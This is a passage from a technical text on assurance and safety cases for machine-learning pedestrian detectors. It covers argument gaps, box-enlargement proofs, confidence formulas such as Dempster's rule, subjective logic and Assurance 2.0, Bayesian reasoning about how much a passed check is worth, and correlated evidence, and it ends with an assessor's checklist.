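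E3 is an ordinary claim about annotation quality, and the team would need evidence for it. A reviewer who only checked whether the stated claims had evidence might not have noticed that E3 was missing. Under the safety standard UL 4600, as cited in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and the evidence itself is valid. The original argument could have met both conditions, with excellent evidence for E1 and E2, and G1 still would not have followed from them.

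### The assumption about new images

Cheng and colleagues call E1 an extremely strong condition and use it to keep the proof simple. If the detector covered every pedestrian in 40,000 training images, E1 would imply that it covers every pedestrian it ever encounters.

Taken literally, E1 is even stronger, because *F*₂ can be any function that turns an image into a box. One such function returns box *X* for training images and a different box *Y* for all others. The statement "*F*₂ returns *X*" is true of every training image, so by E1 it must be true of every image in the operating domain. E1 can therefore hold only if every image in the operating domain is a training image. PVS can't detect this problem, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

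It would be more useful to assume only that the next detected pedestrian comes from the same conditions as those already measured. If the team measures the ratios on *n* pedestrians whom the detector found in images kept out of training, the chance that the next pedestrian's box needs a larger width ratio than any of the *n* is at most 1 in *n* + 1, and the same is true of height. With 20,000 pedestrians from separate encounters, the chance that the enlarged box fails to cover the next person's label is at most about 1 in 10,000. The team should not take the ratios from the training images, as Cheng and colleagues' procedure does, because a network usually draws better boxes on images it was trained on.

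Schuster and colleagues avoid measuring the ratio at all. They prove that if the IoU of a box with its label is at least *α*, then enlarging the box's width and height by

*k* = (2 − *α*) / *α*

is always enough. In the worst case, the box has the right height but covers only part of the width, at one edge of the label. With an IoU of 0.5 and a label 50 pixels wide, the box is 25 pixels wide and its centre is 12.5 pixels from one edge of the label and 37.5 from the other. It has to become three times as wide, as the formula predicts.

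In practice, boxes rarely need to be enlarged so much. In a small set of simulated street images, Schuster and colleagues measured an average width ratio of 1.075 for cars and a maximum of 2.26, counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. A safety distance in the motion planner can replace part of the enlargement. Keeping half a metre away from every box reduces the factor for a car only from 3 to 2.87, because a large car standing at an angle can appear 7.43 metres wide. For a pedestrian no more than 1 metre wide, the same distance reduces the factor to 2. The proof doesn't depend on the training data, but it requires every detection on the road to have an IoU of at least *α*, which the team can't prove either.

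### Missed pedestrians and needless braking

Enlarging boxes does not help a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to enlarge. In the version of the argument that Cheng and colleagues formalized in PVS, the network returns a box for every image, so the formalization cannot represent a miss. If the braking car's detector draws poor boxes around 200 of 1,000 critical pedestrians and misses another 30, enlargement may correct all 200 boxes, but the 30 missed pedestrians are in as much danger as before. The proof supports the claim "if the detector finds a pedestrian, the enlarged box covers them". Showing that the detector finds pedestrians requires separate evidence and is the harder part of the safety case.

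The larger boxes can also make the car brake unnecessarily. A box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall has 2.28 times the area. For a person half a metre wide, the box becomes 95 centimetres wide and extends 22.5 centimetres past them on each side. If that person is waiting at the kerb, 15 centimetres outside the car's path, the box extends into the path and the car may brake.

The extra height can be worse because it can distort distance estimates. If the car's camera is 1.4 metres above the road, a man 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away is 57 pixels high in the image, with his feet 47 pixels below the horizon. Enlarging his box moves its bottom edge down by almost 6 pixels. A program that calculates distance from where the box meets the road would put him about 26.8 metres away, although the detector's contract allows an error of only 50 centimetres. The team could avoid this by calculating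 distances from the original box and using the enlarged one only to decide where the car may drive.

### Why combined confidence can be too high

Few premises in a safety case are certain, so some engineers assign a number to each and use these numbers to calculate confidence in the top claim. One formula is Dempster's rule, which combines degrees of belief from separate sources. If one source supports a claim with a belief of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided, and another supports it with 0.7 and leaves 0.3 undecided, the combined belief is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.94.

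Cheng and colleagues object that the calculation takes the argument's structure for granted. An engineer with 100 per cent confidence in E1 and E2 might use the rule to conclude that G1 is certain, even though G1 doesn't follow without E3. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure of the labels, the argument can't justify more than 90 per cent confidence in G1. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined figure as an upper bound.

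The rule also doesn't fit here because E1 and E2 aren't two witnesses to the same fact, since neither supports G1 without the other. If they have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.56, far below 0.94. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) reports a defence of the rule by the logician Audun Jøsang, who argues that its odd results come from applying it to situations it doesn't fit. That answers the objection about witnesses, but an unstated premise would still leave a gap in the argument whichever formula was used.

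### Arguing for confidence in words

Before calculating anything, a team can ask why anyone should trust each link in the argument. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, mark six places in a safety case where the author owes the reader such a reason. They concern the assumptions about the operating domain, the performance requirements, the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results. For the test data and results, the team has to answer four questions:

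- Could these samples reveal the faults that would violate the requirement?
- Do they represent the operating domain?
- Does reaching the target value go together with fulfilling the detector's contract?
- Does the result extend to the whole domain, even where the causes of failure are unknown?

Burton and colleagues tried this on a requirement that a detector find partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a network on CityPersons and looked for feature maps that respond to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. Ten of these maps had been active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases, but in only 5 to 25 per cent once the lower bodies were covered. Burton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary test set may not reveal that a network focuses too much on the lower body.

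The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The researchers chose these maps because they respond to lower bodies, so the maps would inevitably become less active when the lower bodies were covered. To judge whether the detector relies too much on lower bodies, we would need to know how many pedestrians it misses when they are covered, which Burton and colleagues don't report. In the one masked example they show, the detector still finds the woman.

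Burton and colleagues' four questions are more useful than their experiment. The questions show, for example, that a robustness test can exhaustively check small disturbances to a given image and still leave it unclear how the result relates to the contract or to other images. Burton and colleagues found that existing methods of evaluating performance had only limited value for a safety case, and they hoped that a combination of methods would be convincing.

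### Subjective logic

Herd and Burton try to calculate how doubts about the data and the network weaken a test result. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures in a test,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In their example, a network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. The resulting opinion is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. From this, they calculate an interval of 95.6 to 99.1 per cent for the true recall and suggest using the lower figure. They call it a 95 per cent interval, but it matches a 99 per cent one. The 95 per cent interval would be about 96.2 to 98.9 per cent.

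They then reduce the result according to how well the network's confidence scores match reality. This step, called trust discounting, multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust in the evidence and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. With a trust of 0.995, belief falls to 0.971 and the cautious estimate of recall falls to 94 per cent. Discounting again for gaps in the test data widens the interval quickly. When the data cover 90 per cent of the specified combinations of conditions, the interval's lower end is 70 per cent.

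The method requires a team to state its doubts about labels, coverage and sample size beside the recall figure, but the resulting numbers are hard to interpret. If the braking car's detector finds the pedestrian in all 30,000 encounters and the assessor has 99 per cent trust in the test, discounting raises uncertainty from 0.00007 to 0.01. This is the uncertainty of a test with about 200 encounters, and it raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 150 in 10,000. But the assessor may have meant that there is a 99 per cent chance the test is sound and a 1 per cent chance it is worthless, in which case the upper limit would be about 1.07 in 10,000.

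Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies are needed to show how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. They also do not settle how to express qualitative evidence, such as explanations, as an opinion. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) extend the approach to judging whether a network meets its safety requirements. They note that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a requirement or what target value to set for it.

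### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) put logic before numbers in *Assurance 2.0*. They want the statements below each claim to guarantee it, not just suggest it. A side-claim states anything else the guarantee needs, such as "this list includes all the hazards". If the team can't yet complete a step, it can add a side-claim that something is missing, which stays visible in the diagram until somebody fills the gap. An author who had tried to make each step of the enlargement argument guarantee its claim would probably have found E3 without a theorem prover.

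Their method also separates measurements from the team's conclusions. For the braking car, the measured claim might be "in 190 of 200 heatmaps, the brightest point lay on the pedestrian", while the team wants to conclude that "the detector relies on people rather than on their surroundings". The step from the first claim to the second needs its own justification, including a side-claim that the heatmap method can reveal a false cue in this detector. Tests with randomised weights and planted cues serve as evidence for that side-claim.

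The team also records defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for instance if the team made the heatmaps before it retrained the network. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when the detector stops detecting 30 pedestrians after an editor removes the traffic lights from the images. For each defeater, the team must show that it is mistaken, change the car or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The case is finished when nobody expects credible new information to change the decision.

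*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|5 means that the team has resolved three of five known defeaters. Herd and Burton point out that this doesn't amount to 60 per cent confidence. The two unresolved defeaters may be the serious ones, and a team that looked harder might have found ten instead of five.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They have conventional systems in mind, such as flight controls, and deal with machine learning elsewhere. Nobody understands a pedestrian detector that well. Its developers can still adopt the side-claims and the search for defeaters, but they will find it hard to show that no important doubt remains.

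In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. They had also proposed multiplying the confidence in all the subclaims, or adding up the doubts if the subclaims are correlated. With ten subclaims at 95 per cent each, multiplying gives 60 per cent confidence and adding the doubts gives at least 50 per cent. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument. In their newer method, the formula depends on how the subclaims relate. For example, two different checks for the same fault can raise confidence, whereas a case split by hazard needs every part to hold.

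Bloomfield and Rushby see arguments for and against expressing confidence as a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" differently, which a number might have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on a calculated risk that was far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. Bloomfield and Rushby accept numbers only after dealing with the logic and the defeaters, and mainly for comparing options. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to the risk that people misuse an AI system for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have to set the thresholds themselves.

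### What a passed check is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby's most useful rule for evidence is that it must discriminate between a claim and its opposite. By Bayes' rule, if nearly every network passes a check, then passing it can barely raise the probability that the claim is true.

Call the braking car's detector sound if it responds to people rather than to their surroundings, and say that the assessor starts with 50 per cent confidence that it is. A lenient check, such as looking at heatmaps to see whether they seem reasonable, might pass 95 per cent of sound networks but also 60 per cent of unsound ones. After a pass,

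confidence = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

A stricter check, such as one using images with the usual surroundings edited out, might also pass 95 per cent of sound networks but only 5 per cent of unsound ones. A pass then raises confidence to 95 per cent. The table gives the results for other starting levels of confidence, in per cent.

| Confidence before | After passing the lenient check | After failing the lenient check | After passing the strict check | After failing the strict check |
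|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 68 | 1 |
| 50 | 61 | 11 | 95 | 5 |
| 90 | 93 | 53 | 99 | 32 |

Failing the lenient check is much more informative than passing it, because few sound networks fail. A heatmap can therefore be good evidence against a claim but poor evidence for it.

The 60 and 5 per cent figures are hard to know. A team could estimate them by deliberately training unsound networks, for example with a grey post beside most pedestrians, and counting how many pass. If 1 of 20 passes the strict check, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper limit is about 22 per cent. Using 22 per cent instead of 5 lowers the assessor's confidence after a pass from 95 to 81 per cent. Networks trained to rely on a grey post may also be easier to catch than one that has learned a subtler cue by accident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) generally advise against giving such probabilities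 exact numbers and prefer to judge them as low, medium or high.

### Evidence that shares its test data

If the detector passes two strict checks and their errors are independent, confidence that it is sound rises from 50 to 99.7 per cent. But both checks may use the same 500 images, mostly of people at junctions. An unsound network that passed the first check by recognising junctions would then have a good chance of passing the second. If half of the unsound networks that pass the first check also pass the second, instead of one in twenty, confidence is 97.3 per cent. The remaining doubt is then 2.7 per cent instead of 0.28, or about ten times as large.

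Further lenient checks can be worthless as evidence if they share data. Passing three independent lenient checks would raise confidence to 80 per cent. If exactly the same networks pass all three, the second and third add nothing, and confidence stays at the 61 per cent reached after the first. A safety case with a heatmap study, a concept model and a breakdown of test results may seem to have three kinds of support when all three depend on the same images.

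Shared labels can connect items of evidence in the same way. If annotators overlooked people in wheelchairs, then the miss rate, the rain test and the enlargement ratios will all leave those people out, and the results may still agree. To reduce the overlap, the team can collect images for different checks in different places, use separate annotators and include a test that needs no labels, such as staged encounters on a track. It should also record which dataset, labels and software each item of evidence depends on. Cheng and colleagues leave correlated evidence to future work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using Bayesian networks, which model the dependencies between items, to try out different assumptions.

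### Questions for an assessor

- Does each claim follow from the statements below it? In the enlargement argument, nobody had stated that the labels surround the real pedestrians.
- What must be true for the result to hold on the road? E1 would be true only if the car never saw a new image.
- Which failures can the evidence not reveal? The enlargement ratios come only from pedestrians whom the detector found.
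- What does the safety measure make worse? Taller boxes can make a man appear 3 metres closer than he is.
- Could an unsafe detector reach the required score? A traffic sign detector can have an mAP of 0.90 and miss the stop sign in one frame out of ten.
- Could the result have come out differently? Feature maps chosen because they respond to legs will almost inevitably become less active when someone covers the legs.
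- How often would an unsound network pass? When 60 per cent of them do, a pass raises confidence only from 50 to 61 per cent.
- Does the evidence come from the network that will be in the car? Storing the weights in 8 bits can push a pedestrian's confidence score below the threshold.
- Which items share images, labels or methods? Two checks on the same junctions can leave ten times as much doubt as two independent ones.
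- What did the team try that didn't work? A log with 12 training runs is misleading if the computers recorded 140.
- Whom do the data leave out? A test with 20 wheelchair users can't rule out serious harm to that group.
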